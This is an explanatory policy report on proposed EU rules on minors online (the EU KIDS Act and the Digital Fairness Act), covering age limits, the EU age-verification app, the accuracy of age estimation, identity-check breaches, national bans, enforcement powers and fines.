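| 18 and over | The full service, once the provider has established their age | The same |

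Parents of 13- and 14-year-olds would have to approve new contacts and could shorten the one-hour daily limit but not extend it. They would also have to prove that they are the child's guardians, Meineck reports. This is harder than proving age, because an adult's identity card shows their date of birth but usually doesn't name their children.

The age limit applies to accounts, so a twelve-year-old could still watch videos on a site that doesn't require an account. A fifteen-year-old in Germany could open an account but would still need a parent to consent to the use of personal data, because the EU's data protection rules would not change.

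### Protections up to 18

Minors aged 15 to 17 would get a restricted version of the service. Article 9, as Galissaire describes it, would prohibit social media and video-sharing platforms from using designs intended or likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors. It lists autoplay and endless feeds without meaningful breaks, notifications that prompt minors to return, rewards for posting or livestreaming, and mechanisms that make users return regularly or lose benefits. A streak that resets after a missed day fits the last description.

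According to the Commission's press release, as reported in *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law* (Smalley, 2026), minors' profiles would be private by default, with location, microphone and camera access blocked. Platforms could not send minors push notifications during sleeping hours, and would have to let them reset their recommendations and easily block or mute other users.

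A platform would therefore have to distinguish 14-year-olds from 15-year-olds when they open an account, and 17-year-olds from adults when it decides which features to show.

AI companions and chatbots would be off by default for minors, according to Smalley. *EU proposes Kids Act banning social media for under-13s* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes this more bluntly as switching them off. For an assistant inside a social network, "off by default" is easy to understand: the assistant stays hidden until the user activates it. The meaning is less clear for a separate chatbot app that a teenager has deliberately opened.

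### When a provider would have to check

Social networks and video-sharing platforms would have to verify the age of anyone opening a new account. For existing accounts, they could estimate the user's age, for instance from the account's opening date or a credit card on file. Games, chatbots and AI companions could choose between verification and estimation, according to a senior EU official quoted in Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*.

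For these other services, the check depends on what the provider wants to offer. Meineck explains that a covered service could stay open to everyone in a version suitable for children, and would have to establish a user's age before offering more. The provider of a puzzle game with no chat, purchases or addictive features might never need to check ages. But app stores would have to label apps by age and make sure users are old enough before they install them, so a player might still face an age check at the store.

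Reclaim The Net, a website that campaigns against online surveillance, warned that providers would disable accounts of unknown age and treat adults who refuse a check as children. The claim about disabling accounts is correct for social networks and video-sharing platforms covered by the age limit. Dreyer reports that these platforms would have six months to find out whether account holders are under 15, and would then have to deactivate every account whose holder's age they could not establish.

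Many long-standing users would not have to go through a check, though, because the provider could skip it if it is highly certain that the account holder is over 15. Even someone who opened an account at age eight in January 2016 would be 18 by now, so the age of the account would be enough proof without a document or a face scan.

The second claim is right for some services but understates the restriction on others. Galissaire confirms that the protections would apply by default until age assurance shows that a user is over 18. An adult who refuses a check could therefore still use a chatbot or a game, but only in the version for minors. An adult who refuses a check when opening a new account on a large social network would not get the account. The one-hour limit would not apply to either adult, because it is part of the special arrangements for children under 15.

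Simeon de Brouwer of EDRi objects that platforms should have to prove they are safe, rather than users having to prove they are old enough. The Commission answers that the law would require both. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said that an age limit does not relieve companies of responsibility for their content. But the default is awkward for adults, who would have to prove their age to get back features that the DFA treats as potentially harmful to them too.

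### What the DSA guidelines already recommend

Platforms can start checking ages without waiting for the new law. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on Article 28 of the DSA recommend age assurance as one way to keep minors away from unsuitable content and contact, with the method depending on the risk.

| Situation | Recommended method |
|---|---|
| Pornography, gambling, or sales of alcohol, tobacco or drugs | Age verification |
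| The platform's own terms require users to be 18 because of a risk to minors | Age verification |
| National or EU law sets a minimum age for the service | Age verification |
| Other high risks that milder measures cannot reduce | Age verification |
| Medium risks, or a minimum age below 18 that the platform has set because of a risk | Age estimation can be enough |
| Low risks | Other protections may be enough |

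The Commission does not accept self-declaration as suitable in any of these cases. The EU's portal for young people, Better Internet for Kids, calls it "easy to cheat". Before introducing a check, a platform should consider whether a less intrusive measure would work. It should also offer more than one method and let users challenge a wrong result.

Brandstätter (2025) reported in *Online services get up to 12 months to apply age verification* that high-risk platforms could estimate ages for up to 12 months while suitable verification tools were not yet available. That period ended in July 2026. The guidelines remain non-binding, but ignoring them is risky. In April 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary finding that Meta had done too little to keep children under 13 off Instagram and Facebook. It has made similar findings against four pornography platforms.

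Platforms must protect minors while collecting as little data about them as possible, which lawyers at King & Spalding describe as extremely difficult. The EU KIDS Act would remove part of this difficulty by stating when an age check is compulsory.

### How the EU app proves an age

The Commission has developed an app that is meant to prove a person's age without revealing who they are, for example when they open an account on a video-sharing platform.

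1. She installs the app and proves her age to an issuer, which can be a public authority or an approved company. She could do so with her passport or ID card, as Shepparton News reported, or with her country's electronic identity system.
2. The issuer checks the evidence and sends her phone a token, a small digitally signed file confirming that she is over 18. It contains neither her name nor her date of birth.
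3. The platform asks for proof of age. Anna approves the request, and the app sends the token straight to the platform.
4. The platform checks the signature against a list of trusted issuers and lets her in.

The platform learns that the user is old enough. The issuer learned Anna's identity when she enrolled, but it does not find out where she uses the token, because the app does not contact the issuer again.

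If Anna used the same token everywhere, a video platform and a gambling site could still compare its signature in their records and see that they had the same customer. The app's technical specification therefore makes each token single-use, so the sites have no shared signature to match, and recommends issuing tokens in batches of 30.

Even with single-use tokens, the issuer and a platform could together work out which visitor was Anna if the issuer kept copies of her tokens and the platform kept those it received. A zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method of convincing someone that a statement is true without showing them the evidence, would prevent this. Anna's app would keep the token and use it to compute a fresh proof that she holds one with a valid signature. The platform could check the proof without seeing the token, so even the issuer could not link the proof to Anna.

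| | Uploading an ID to a checking company | EU app with single-use tokens | EU app with zero-knowledge proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the platform learns | Often only the result | Whether the user is old enough | Whether the user is old enough |
| What the checker or issuer learns | The user's identity and usually which platform asked | The user's identity, but not where they use the tokens | The user's identity, but not where they use the proof |
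| Could two platforms match the user? | Possibly, through the checking company | Not from the tokens | Not from the proofs |
| Could the issuer and a platform identify the user together? | Yes | Yes, if both kept the tokens | Not from the proof |

Von der Leyen said that the service would receive a "single piece of information", whether the user is old enough. The app sends only that, but the platform also receives Anna's internet address when she visits, and probably an email address and a record of the videos she watches. Strong anonymity also makes it harder to detect adults who share their proof of age with children. If proofs cannot be linked to each other, one adult could supply them for twenty children without the platform detecting it.

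The European Digital Identity Wallet works in a similar way, but it can also store a full set of identity data and documents such as a driving licence. Users can still disclose only that they are over 18. EU law requires every member state to offer a wallet by the end of 2026. *EU Commission proposes broad scope for tiered age assurance* (Burt, 2026) reports that the Commission sees the wallets as the long-term basis for age verification, which would make the separate app a temporary solution.

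In April 2026, the Commission issued a non-binding recommendation asking member states to make at least one suitable age verification tool available by 31 December, according to the law blog Inside Privacy. It also plans a certification scheme with a public list of approved issuers and independent security tests (European Commission, 2026).

Some people will have trouble enrolling. De Brouwer points out that the app and the wallets need a smartphone and an identity document, which marginalised people often lack. JD Supra's *European Commission announces digital age verification app* reports that the Commission had said the app would run on any device, but that would not help someone without an identity document. Wallets are voluntary under EU law, and services may not shut out people who decline to use one, so a platform would have to accept another method. For a new social media account,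 though, this might only mean showing the same document to a different company.

The minimum age of 15 creates a similar problem for teenagers. Germany, for example, requires identity cards only from 16, so some fifteen-year-olds entitled to an account might have no document to prove their age.

### How accurate age estimates are

Age estimation lets people avoid showing a document, but it misjudges some people's ages. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested six facial age estimation programs in 2024. On visa photographs, the best program was off by an average of 3.1 years, compared with 4.3 years for the best one in 2014. Errors were nearly always larger for women than for men.

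The Australian government commissioned a trial of more than 60 age assurance products before its ban on social media accounts for under-16s took effect. ABC News reported in June 2025 that face scans in early tests on school pupils came within 18 months of the true age in 85% of cases. According to The Guardian, the final report put accuracy at 92% for people aged 18 or over and described a grey zone of two to three years on either side of 16. The EU's limits of 15 and 18 both fall inside that zone.

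Rijo writes that regulators accept false-positive rates of 3% to 10%. For example, suppose a service has 180,000 users who are minors and 820,000 who are adults, and the system makes errors equally often in both groups.

| Error rate | Adults it would treat as minors | Minors it would treat as adults |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 24,600 | 5,400 |
| 8% | 65,600 | 14,400 |
| 10% | 82,000 | 18,000 |

Even at a 3% error rate, the system would misjudge more than four times as many adults as minors, because there are more adults. The averages also make it look more reliable with teenagers than it is. If the minors are spread evenly across all ages, about 30,000 of them are 15, 16 or 17. Nearly all the errors with minors would fall in this group, since a reasonable program would not mistake a six-year-old for an adult. At an 8% error rate, almost half of these older teenagers would pass as adults.

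A provider can let fewer minors through by adding a margin, for example by accepting only people who look at least 25. A fifty-year-old would usually pass on the estimate alone, but most of the service's roughly 70,000 users aged 18 to 24 would need a second check, probably with a document.

These figures are for age estimates based on faces. The EU KIDS Act would also allow estimates based on account histories and payment cards, which can be much more accurate for long-standing users. A card is weaker evidence of a new user's age, because they may have borrowed it from a parent.

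### Breaches at identity-checking companies

Critics' main fear is that companies will fail to protect the documents people show them. In early September 2026, news broke that, for more than a year, hackers had been able to see the identity documents one verification company scanned. Masnick reports in *age assurance*, a collection of his articles on the website Techdirt, that the hackers had 153 million scans of driving licences and added 400,000 more on the day the breach became public. He concludes that no form of age verification is safe.

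Smaller breaches had preceded it. In May 2024 a website published data from Outabox, an Australian company that scanned visitors' faces and documents at bars and clubs. The website claimed to hold more than a million records. A month later the news site 404 Media reported that AU10TIX, which checked identities for companies such as TikTok and Uber, had left administrators' login details exposed for over a year. In October 2025 Discord, a chat platform, announced that attackers had got into a supplier's customer service system and might have seen identity documents of about 70,000 users. Many of those users had sent a document to appeal after a milder check estimated their age wrongly.

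The Commission can reply that its app avoids the weakness these cases share, a large store of documents at the company that checks them. According to its press release, the app stores neither identity documents nor biometric data. This is a good answer for platforms, because a hacker would find no passports there. It is less complete for issuers, who must see some evidence of age. An issuer that deletes this evidence immediately has little for hackers to steal, but one that keeps it for audits could become the next target. Masnick's conclusion is therefore too broad, but the system's safety would depend on what issuers are allowed to keep.

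Mitchell Rutledge of CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, complains that the proposal leaves the technical and security standards to later Commission acts. He says Europeans would have to "trust a system before anyone knows how it's actually going to be built".

### Flaws in the EU app

Soon after von der Leyen declared the app ready in April 2026, Paul Moore, a British security consultant, showed that someone with access to the files on a phone could get past the app's PIN in under two minutes. The app kept the PIN in a settings file but did not tie it cryptographically to the stored proof of age. Moore could delete the PIN entries from the file, choose a new PIN and use the previous owner's proof. He could also reset the counter that limited wrong guesses and turn off the fingerprint check, because both settings were in the same file.

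The Commission replied that Moore had tested a demonstration version and that developers had fixed the problem. The flaw mattered because the PIN stops a thirteen-year-old from using an adult's proof on a borrowed phone. The flaw did not reveal anyone's passport to a website or break the cryptography behind the tokens. Moore could find it so quickly because the code is public, which is a reason to publish the code, but also to test it before announcing that it is ready.

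### How people get around checks

Even if the app has no flaws, a child can ask an older sister to approve the request. The app proves that its owner is old enough, but it doesn't prove that the owner is the person watching. Platforms could ask for new proof from time to time, but a willing sister would approve those requests too.

When the UK began to enforce age checks in July 2025, users fooled Discord's face scan with the face of a character from the video game *Death Stranding*. Many people also used virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country. The VPN provider Proton reported that hourly sign-ups had risen by more than 1,400%. An EU-wide law would be somewhat harder to avoid than a national one, because users would have to appear to be outside the EU, for example by connecting through a server in Switzerland.

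The best evidence on a whole population comes from Australia. Smalley reports that researchers working for the Australian government found that 61% of children aged 12 to 15 could still use accounts on major platforms despite the country's ban. Australia's online safety regulator says platforms closed about 4.7 million accounts in the ban's first weeks. Both figures can be true, because one child may have had several accounts or opened a new one after losing an old one.

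The Australian result does not apply directly to the EU, because Australian law, as quoted by Slaughter and May, requires platforms only to take "reasonable steps", while the EU KIDS Act would require verification for every new account. That should stop more children from typing in a false birth date and trying again, but it would do little about accounts that adults open for them. A check that most adults must pass is also harder to defend if a large share of the children it targets still get through.

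### National laws on hold

Several governments did not want to wait for an EU rule. By 11 May 2026, 23 of the 27 member states were at least considering laws of their own, according to BISI's *The EU’s Age Verification Efforts*. The Next Web (2026) listed planned age limits of 14 in Austria, 15 in Denmark and Slovenia, and 16 in Spain.

France went furthest with a ban on social media for under-15s, but its Constitutional Council struck it down in August 2026, as Inside Privacy explains. The Council found that the ban restricted free expression disproportionately and that lawmakers had not provided the safeguards needed to protect privacy during the age checks it would require. The EU KIDS Act restricts expression less than a complete ban because it lets under-15s watch without an account and 13-year-olds join with a parent. A well-designed app helps protect privacy, but the French ruling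 suggests that courts will look for the safeguards in the law itself.

In November 2026 the Commission froze national laws in Austria and in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The EU Commission’s Approach to Age Verification* had already treated challenges to national bans as part of the Commission's strategy in the spring. The obvious legal tool is a 2015 directive that requires member states to notify the Commission of draft rules for online services before adopting them. If the Commission finds within three months that a draft covers the same matter as an EU proposal, the country must wait 12 months from the notification before adopting it. The wait is 18 months if the Council adopts its first-reading position during that time.

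If a government adopted rules during the freeze, platforms could refuse to comply, because the EU's Court of Justice has held that national courts must not apply technical rules adopted in breach of this procedure. The directive allows urgent measures to protect minors, but only in serious and unforeseeable circumstances. Austria would find it hard to argue that the problem was unforeseeable after several years of public debate about children and social media.

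The Commission argues for a freeze on the grounds that 27 different age limits would force platforms to build 27 systems and would protect children unequally. Leersen and Van Hoboken (2026), in a legal study of minimum ages, also see advantages in acting at EU level, where the DSA already provides the most developed supervision. In Austria, however, the freeze means that a national limit of 14 has to wait for a European limit of 15, which Parliament and the Council may change, delay or reject. Until then, platforms in Austria remain subject to the DSA and its non-binding guidelines.

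## Who would enforce the rules, with what fines and when

National consumer authorities would handle most breaches of the DFA, as they now do under the UCPD. If a shop that sells only in the Netherlands profiled schoolchildren for advertising, the Dutch authority would deal with it. When a practice harms people in several countries, the authorities work together under the Consumer Protection Cooperation (CPC) Regulation of 2017. They can collect evidence for each other and negotiate jointly with the company. If the talks fail, each authority has to order changes or impose fines in its own country.

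The Commission helps coordinate these cases but cannot enforce the rules itself, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026). In an earlier case under the current system, BEUC complained about TikTok in February 2021, and the Irish and Swedish authorities led the talks. TikTok made several commitments 16 months later, in June 2022, such as showing the estimated price of its virtual coins in local currency, and the case ended without a fine.

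Article 30(4) of the DFA would let the Commission investigate and act against "widespread infringements with a Union dimension". Under the current CPC Regulation, these are ones likely to harm consumers in at least two-thirds of the member states, together accounting for at least two-thirds of the EU's population. That means at least 18 countries and about 300 million people. If the revised regulation keeps this threshold, the Commission could act against a streaming service that hid its autoplay switch throughout the EU, but not against a game that sold loot boxes to minors only in Germany, France, Italy and Spain, even though more than half of the EU's population lives there.

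The national authorities would still handle that case, but they would have to work faster. EUbusiness reports that the revised CPC Regulation would set deadlines for the main steps of joint cases. It would also require companies from outside the EU to appoint a legal representative inside it. The clothing shop in Shenzhen would then have someone in the EU who must cooperate with the authorities, though collecting a fine would still be hard if the shop kept no money or goods there.

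EuroCommerce and two other retail associations, which oppose much of the DFA, accept a stronger role for the Commission if its powers are clearly defined and proportionate. They stand to gain from central enforcement because, they say, sellers outside the EU ignore rules that European shops follow.

### Why the Commission wants a regulation

Because the UCPD is a directive, a company that misleads customers in Poland breaks the Polish law that implements it, not the UCPD. To act against the same conduct across the EU, the Commission would have to apply 27 national laws, and the company could argue about the wording of each. Under a regulation, the Commission could rely on one article for the whole case.

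The European Commission overstates slightly when it calls this change a legal precondition. The European Central Bank applies national laws that implement EU directives when it supervises banks. But the ECB needed a special legal arrangement for this, and it has to work with differences between national laws that a single text would largely remove. Sibony and colleagues also expect a regulation to reduce differences in interpretation and make cross-border enforcement easier.

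Central enforcement would depend on both the DFA and the new CPC Regulation. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Commission would exercise its Article 30(4) powers under Chapter III of that regulation. If Parliament and the Council adopted only the DFA, its duties would apply, but the Commission would have no procedure for enforcing them.

### What follows from a breach

Article 5(4)(c) makes any breach of a digital fairness duty unfair in itself, so an official could check an off switch fairly simply, by opening the app, finding the switch and testing whether it works. The official would still have to show that the duty applies, which is harder for a feature that Article 17 does not name or for a loot box sold to someone who may be a minor.

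The same provision would let consumers use the remedies for unfair practices. Since 2022, the UCPD has required member states to ensure that harmed consumers can get compensation and, where relevant, a lower price or an end to the contract. Consumer associations can also bring collective actions.

These remedies work better for purchases than for lost time. A parent whose child spent €80 on unlawful loot boxes has a clear loss to claim. A subscriber to a streaming service without an autoplay switch might be able to leave the contract early. Someone who lost 40 hours to a free video app paid nothing, so a price reduction is useless, and a court would have to decide whether lost time counts as damage. For free services, an order to change the design would usually matter more than compensation.

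### How large the fines could be

Article 35(6) would let the Commission fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog reports that the DFA would keep the UCPD's rule on fines by national authorities in cases under the CPC Regulation. Under that rule, each member state must set a maximum fine of at least 4% of the company's annual turnover in the countries concerned, or at least €2 million if information about turnover is unavailable.

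The 4% is the lowest maximum fine a state may set. A state could set its maximum at 8%, and an authority could fine a company 0.1% for a minor breach that the company quickly corrected. The rule covers only cases under the CPC Regulation, so a state could set a lower maximum for purely domestic cases.

If a company had a worldwide turnover of €10 billion, including €400 million from the countries concerned, the Commission could fine it up to €600 million. In a national case, the law would have to set the maximum fine at €16 million or more. The Commission's maximum is 37.5 times that €16 million, mainly because it is based on worldwide turnover rather than turnover in the countries concerned.

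The gap would shrink in a case covering more of the EU. If the same company earned €3 billion across all 27 countries, 4% would be €120 million, still a fifth of the Commission's ceiling. A large company would therefore have good reason to argue that its conduct affected too few countries for the Commission to act.

For small companies, the percentages produce modest maximum fines. A games studio with €5 million in turnover in the countries concerned might face a maximum of €200,000. If it refused to reveal its turnover, the maximum would have to be at least €2 million, so it would have a strong reason to disclose it.

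### What the DSA cases have achieved

The Commission can already fine large platforms up to 6% of turnover under the DSA, and it has used that law against addictive design since 2024. Its quickest result concerned TikTok Lite, a version of the app that gave users in France and Spain points for watching videos and inviting friends. The Commission opened a case in April 2024. TikTok promised to withdraw the rewards programme from the EU permanently, and the Commission made that promise binding in August, 105 days after opening the case.

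The rewards programme was new and separate from the main app, so TikTok could give it up with little loss. The cases about the feeds have moved more slowly.

| Company | Investigation opened | Preliminary finding | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | February 2024 | 6 February 2026 | Infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and recommendations |
| Meta | May 2024 | 10 July 2026 | The same features on Instagram and Facebook |
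| TikTok | February 2024 | 6 November 2026 | "Rabbit holes" in the "For You" feed |

In a preliminary finding, the Commission tells a company which rules it appears to have broken. The company can then examine the evidence and reply before any final decision or fine. None of the three findings had led to a final decision by mid-November 2026. MediaPost's *TikTok Safety Policies For Minors Violate Digital Services Act* (2026) describes a further finding against TikTok in July, on risks to minors such as cyberbullying and predatory behaviour.

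The design cases rely on two general duties that the DSA places on the largest platforms. Article 34 requires them to assess the risks of their services carefully, and Article 35 requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). In the November case, the Commission found that TikTok had done neither properly for users whose feeds repeatedly show them videos about sadness, isolation or body image.

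*EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026) reports that the Commission wants changes under which TikTok would have to give more weight to what users say they want to see and stop using viewing time to choose videos. TikTok already has a "not interested" button, but the Commission considers it ineffective. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials told journalists this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate".

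The European Commission suggested that Meta turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add effective screen-time breaks and make recommendations less dependent on engagement. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) describes the legal basis as contestable and the decision as largely strategic and symbolic. Article 35 of the DSA lists redesigning a service as one possible measure against a risk, but it does not mention autoplay or require any particular default. Meta could therefore argue that its existing time-management tools are a reasonable alternative, and the Commission would have to prove that they are not enough.

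Dittmer (2026) concludes in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* that lasting change requires clear, binding design rules. Article 17 would be such a rule, and an authority could check compliance in minutes. But it would require less than the Commission wants from Meta, since adults would have to turn the features off themselves. It also would not control how platforms choose the videos in a feed, which is the subject of the November case.

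Fines under the DSA could be large, but TikTok may not face one until 2027. Its parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for a turnover of up to $186 billion in 2025, according to *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), and 6% of that is about $11 billion. The Commission's first DSA fine was far smaller: €120 million, imposed on the social network X in December 2025, partly because its blue tick misled users about which accounts were verified. That decision came almost 17 months after the preliminary finding. At the same pace, TikTok would receive a decision on infinite scroll and autoplay in July 2027. A fine in the November case could also come in 2027, according to Reuters' *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026).

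### Which authority would act where laws overlap

Who enforces the rules would depend partly on the service. If a language-learning app lacked an off switch, a consumer authority would deal with it, since only the DFA would cover such an app. On a small video-sharing platform, a consumer authority could enforce the DFA while the DSA regulator in the platform's home country enforced the DSA's Article 28 on protecting minors.

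The Commission alone supervises the largest platforms' duties on systemic risks under the DSA. It could also enforce the DFA against them if an infringement were widespread enough, so it might choose between the two laws for TikTok or Instagram. The DFA would be easier to use when a platform lacks a switch to turn off a feature such as autoplay, while the DSA would be easier to use against the feed as a whole. A working switch would satisfy Article 17 of the DFA, but the Commission could still consider autoplay too risky under the DSA to leave on by default.

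National authorities might still act when the Commission is investigating the same company. The Commission opened a DSA investigation into TikTok in February 2024. The next month, Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, fined TikTok €10 million for an unfair commercial practice. It objected to poor protection of minors from dangerous videos and to recommendations that pushed users to spend more time on the app.

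The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits punishing anyone twice for the same offence, so a company cannot simply receive the full penalty from every authority for the same conduct. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which Italy had fined Volkswagen €5 million under consumer law and Germany had fined it €1 billion, both over its diesel cars. The court held that a consumer-law fine can count as a criminal penalty under this rule, whatever national law calls it. Authorities may still run parallel cases under different laws, but only under strict conditions, including that they coordinate and keep the total penalty proportionate. Adding the DSA and DFA ceilings to get €1.2 billion for the company with a €10 billion turnover would therefore be misleading.

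The EU KIDS Act would create another possible case against a platform that shows autoplay to a fifteen-year-old. If the DSA's authorities enforced it, they would handle most questions about children on platforms, but consumer authorities would still handle the DFA's rules on games. Lawmakers could prevent much of the duplication by naming a lead authority for each kind of breach and requiring it to share its evidence.

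### When the rules could apply

Parliament and the Council must each settle a position before they negotiate a common text. In Parliament, the Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO) is the natural choice to lead. Ströbele Romero reported that its members debated the plans on 9 November 2026. The committee would propose amendments, and the full Parliament would approve Parliament's negotiating position. Meanwhile, ministers' representatives would prepare the Council's position.

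The DFA has no fixed adoption date. The DSA entered into force 23 months after the Commission proposed it. If the DFA took equally long, it would enter into force in October 2028. Article 40 would then give businesses 12 months to prepare, so the duties would apply from October 2029. A dispute over opt-in or the Commission's new powers could delay this. The delay could grow if the proposal is still unfinished at the next European elections, due in June 2029, because the new Parliament would have to decide whether to continue with it.

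The companion laws also need compatible dates. If the DFA applied before the EU KIDS Act, social networks, which the DFA exempts, could keep selling loot boxes to minors after games had to stop. If the CPC Regulation were delayed, national authorities would enforce the new duties under the existing system, without Commission fines.

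## Does the Act extend age checks to nearly everyone?

Companies that can be fined for offering minors prohibited features have a reason to find out which users are minors. On 12 November 2026, the day after the Commission published the proposal, Ken Macon of Reclaim The Net argued that age checks would therefore spread to nearly all internet users. His argument has four steps.

1. The DFA binds every trader that deals with consumers in the EU.
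2. Several of its duties depend on knowing who is a minor.
3. A trader that does not know its users' ages risks a fine.
4. Traders will therefore check everyone, whatever the text says about not having to collect extra data.

Reclaim The Net is an advocacy site whose articles argue against censorship and online surveillance. Macon is predicting how companies will behave, so a reassuring clause in the law cannot refute the conclusion. Companies often do more than the law requires if it costs little and keeps them out of trouble.

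### Many traders, few restricted features

Macon is right about the scope, since the DFA would bind even a bakery in Ghent that sells cakes on its website.

But the bakery would need to know a customer's age only if it used one of the few features that the DFA restricts for minors. Paid currencies, loot boxes and paid advantages are found mostly in games, and few bakeries personalise prices. The off switch for addictive features would work the same way at every age.

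Macon's argument is most plausible for advertising based on profiling, which is much more common. Thousands of news sites, shops and apps use it. But the large social networks are exempt from both Article 12 and the loot-box ban. If they check their users' ages, it will mostly be because of the DSA or the EU KIDS Act.

### Whether ignorance is risky

Under some laws, a business that doesn't know a customer's age does risk a fine. If a shop can be fined for selling beer to a sixteen-year-old regardless of what the cashier believed, the cashier should ask every young-looking customer for an identity card.

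Articles 12 and 13, on advertising and prices, work differently because the duties they impose depend on what the trader already knows. A trader that knows nothing about a visitor's age has no duty under them. An age check would give it that knowledge and so create the duty, which gives companies that earn money from profiling a reason to avoid learning visitors' ages.

Macon's claim is more accurate for games directed at minors. The ban on loot boxes for minors applies to these games even if the studio doesn't know its players' ages. If the studio wants to keep selling loot boxes to adults, it needs some way to tell which players are adults.

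All other traders also face some risk because the threshold of reasonable certainty is undefined. An authority would judge a trader's decision afterwards, perhaps following a parent's complaint. A cautious lawyer might recommend an age check just so that the trader has evidence to show the authority.

### Requiring, relying on and rewarding age checks

The claim that the Act "extends" age checks can mean that it requires them, relies on checks required elsewhere, or rewards companies for introducing them.

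The DFA would not require age verification. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* reports that the Commission had asked for views on making age verification or estimation mandatory for some digital products accessible to minors. Leersen and Van Hoboken had suggested using the DFA proposal to amend the DSA, for example to streamline the age assurance duties of unsafe social media platforms. The Commission instead put its rules on age assurance in the EU KIDS Act.

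A law can, however, lead to age checks that its text never mentions. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that Article 28 of the DSA does not mention age verification. But the Commission's guidelines on that article recommend it in several situations. According to EDRi's *Age verification gains traction*, the first draft of the guidelines was only cautiously positive about age assurance, and the replies to the consultation leaned against it. The final version still went further than the draft.

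The same could happen to the DFA. The Commission published guidance on the UCPD in 2021 and could do the same for its successor. Guidance could not override the clause on extra data in Articles 12 and 13, but it could recommend age checks for games directed at minors that also sell loot boxes to adults.

The DFA relies on age checks that other laws require, since it would treat their results as evidence that a user is a minor. CERRE had argued that a DFA with specific rules for minors would have to address age assurance. If the EU KIDS Act passes, many people would go through a check in an app store or a game whether or not the DFA existed, so attributing those checks to the DFA would count them twice.

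But the DFA could give age-check results more uses. The result of a check that someone passed to install a game might later affect which advertisements a shop could show them, if data protection law and the EU KIDS Act allowed the shop to receive it. People who worry about age checks have reason to watch this reuse of results, even though it involves no new check.

Whether the DFA rewards companies for checking ages depends on what the alternatives cost.

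### A studio's costs

Suppose a game has 850,000 adult and 150,000 minor players, and the adults spend an average of €4 a year each on loot boxes. All figures in this example are invented. The studio has to stop selling loot boxes to players it should treat as minors, so the question is how much of the adults' €3.4 million a year it can keep.

A game company with one million players could remove loot boxes for everyone and lose all the revenue from them. It could instead check every player's age at €0.20 each, which would cost €200,000. If the checks put off adults who account for 10% of loot box spending, it would lose another €340,000. It could also check only players who try to buy a loot box, which would cost €20,000 if 100,000 people did so in a year. Or it could rely on information it already has, such as the birth dates in players' accounts.

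| What the studio does | Cost of checks | Adult spending lost | Total cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes loot boxes for everyone | €0 | €3,400,000 | €3,400,000 |
| Checks every player | €200,000 | €340,000 | €540,000 |
| Checks only players who try to buy | €20,000 | €340,000 | €360,000 |
| Relies on existing data | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Almost nothing, if regulators accept it |

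If regulators accept the existing data, the studio has no financial reason to check anyone. If they don't, checking players is far cheaper than giving up loot boxes. Checking every player would cost as much as removing the boxes only if adults who account for about 94% of the spending refused to be checked.

If regulators don't say whether existing data are enough, doubt alone could lead the studio to check ages. If it saw a 10% chance each year of a €3 million fine for relying on existing data, the expected cost would be €300,000, slightly less than the cost of checking the buyers. At 20% it would be €600,000, more than the cost of checking every player. Clear guidance that existing data are enough would therefore prevent many checks.

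For this game, the studio would have a fair case for relying on existing data. Minors are 15% of its players, below the 25% that the leaked draft's recitals treated as a significant part of the audience. If the game's marketing and age rating also point to a general audience, the studio could sell loot boxes to everyone except players whose accounts show that they are minors.

The case would be much weaker if the studio gave the game a cartoon hero and advertised it on children's television. The studio would then need good evidence that a buyer was an adult, and a typed birth date might not be enough, because a ten-year-old could have entered it.

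The example also gives reason to doubt that age checks would reach nearly everyone. Because the DFA restricts particular features, a studio can check age only before a player accesses a loot box and let others play without a check. That is cheaper for the studio and exposes fewer people's data. Checking all players would make sense mainly if nearly all of them used a restricted feature or if another law already required it.

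Checks would also be uncommon where adults spend little. If the average adult in this game spent only €0.20 a year on loot boxes, removing them would lose the company €170,000, less than the cost of checking every player. Advertising usually earns a website very little from each visitor, and asking for proof of age would drive many away. A news site would probably replace profiled advertisements with ones that match the article rather than check visitors' ages.

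### What companies did under similar laws

The closest precedent for Article 12 is the DSA's similarly worded ban on profiled advertising to minors. Large platforms responded to that ban without making all their users prove their age. TikTok stopped showing personalised advertisements to users aged 13 to 17 in Europe in July 2023, and Meta announced that it would pause all advertising to under-18s there from November.

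In response to the US children's privacy law, which protects children under 13, many social networks banned under-13s and asked new users for a birth date, which children could easily invent. YouTube took a different approach after agreeing in 2019 to pay $170 million to settle a case under the law. From January 2020, it treated everyone who watched a video made for children as a child, whatever their age, and stopped showing personalised advertisements on those videos.

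That approach requires no age checks, but Johnson, Lin, Cooper and Zhong found in *COPPAcalypse?* that after the change, creators of children's videos produced 13% less content than comparable creators of other videos. The European studio faces a similar choice between removing a feature for everyone and checking ages, although loot boxes would be less of a loss to children than videos.

In December 2022, Epic Games, which makes *Fortnite*, introduced limited accounts for players who said they were under 13 or below their country's age of digital consent. These players could start playing at once, but could not use voice chat or buy anything with real money until a parent agreed. Adults could get a full account by entering a birth date. In the same month, Epic agreed to pay a $275 million penalty under the same law. The limited accounts resemble what Article 14 would require for virtual currencies.

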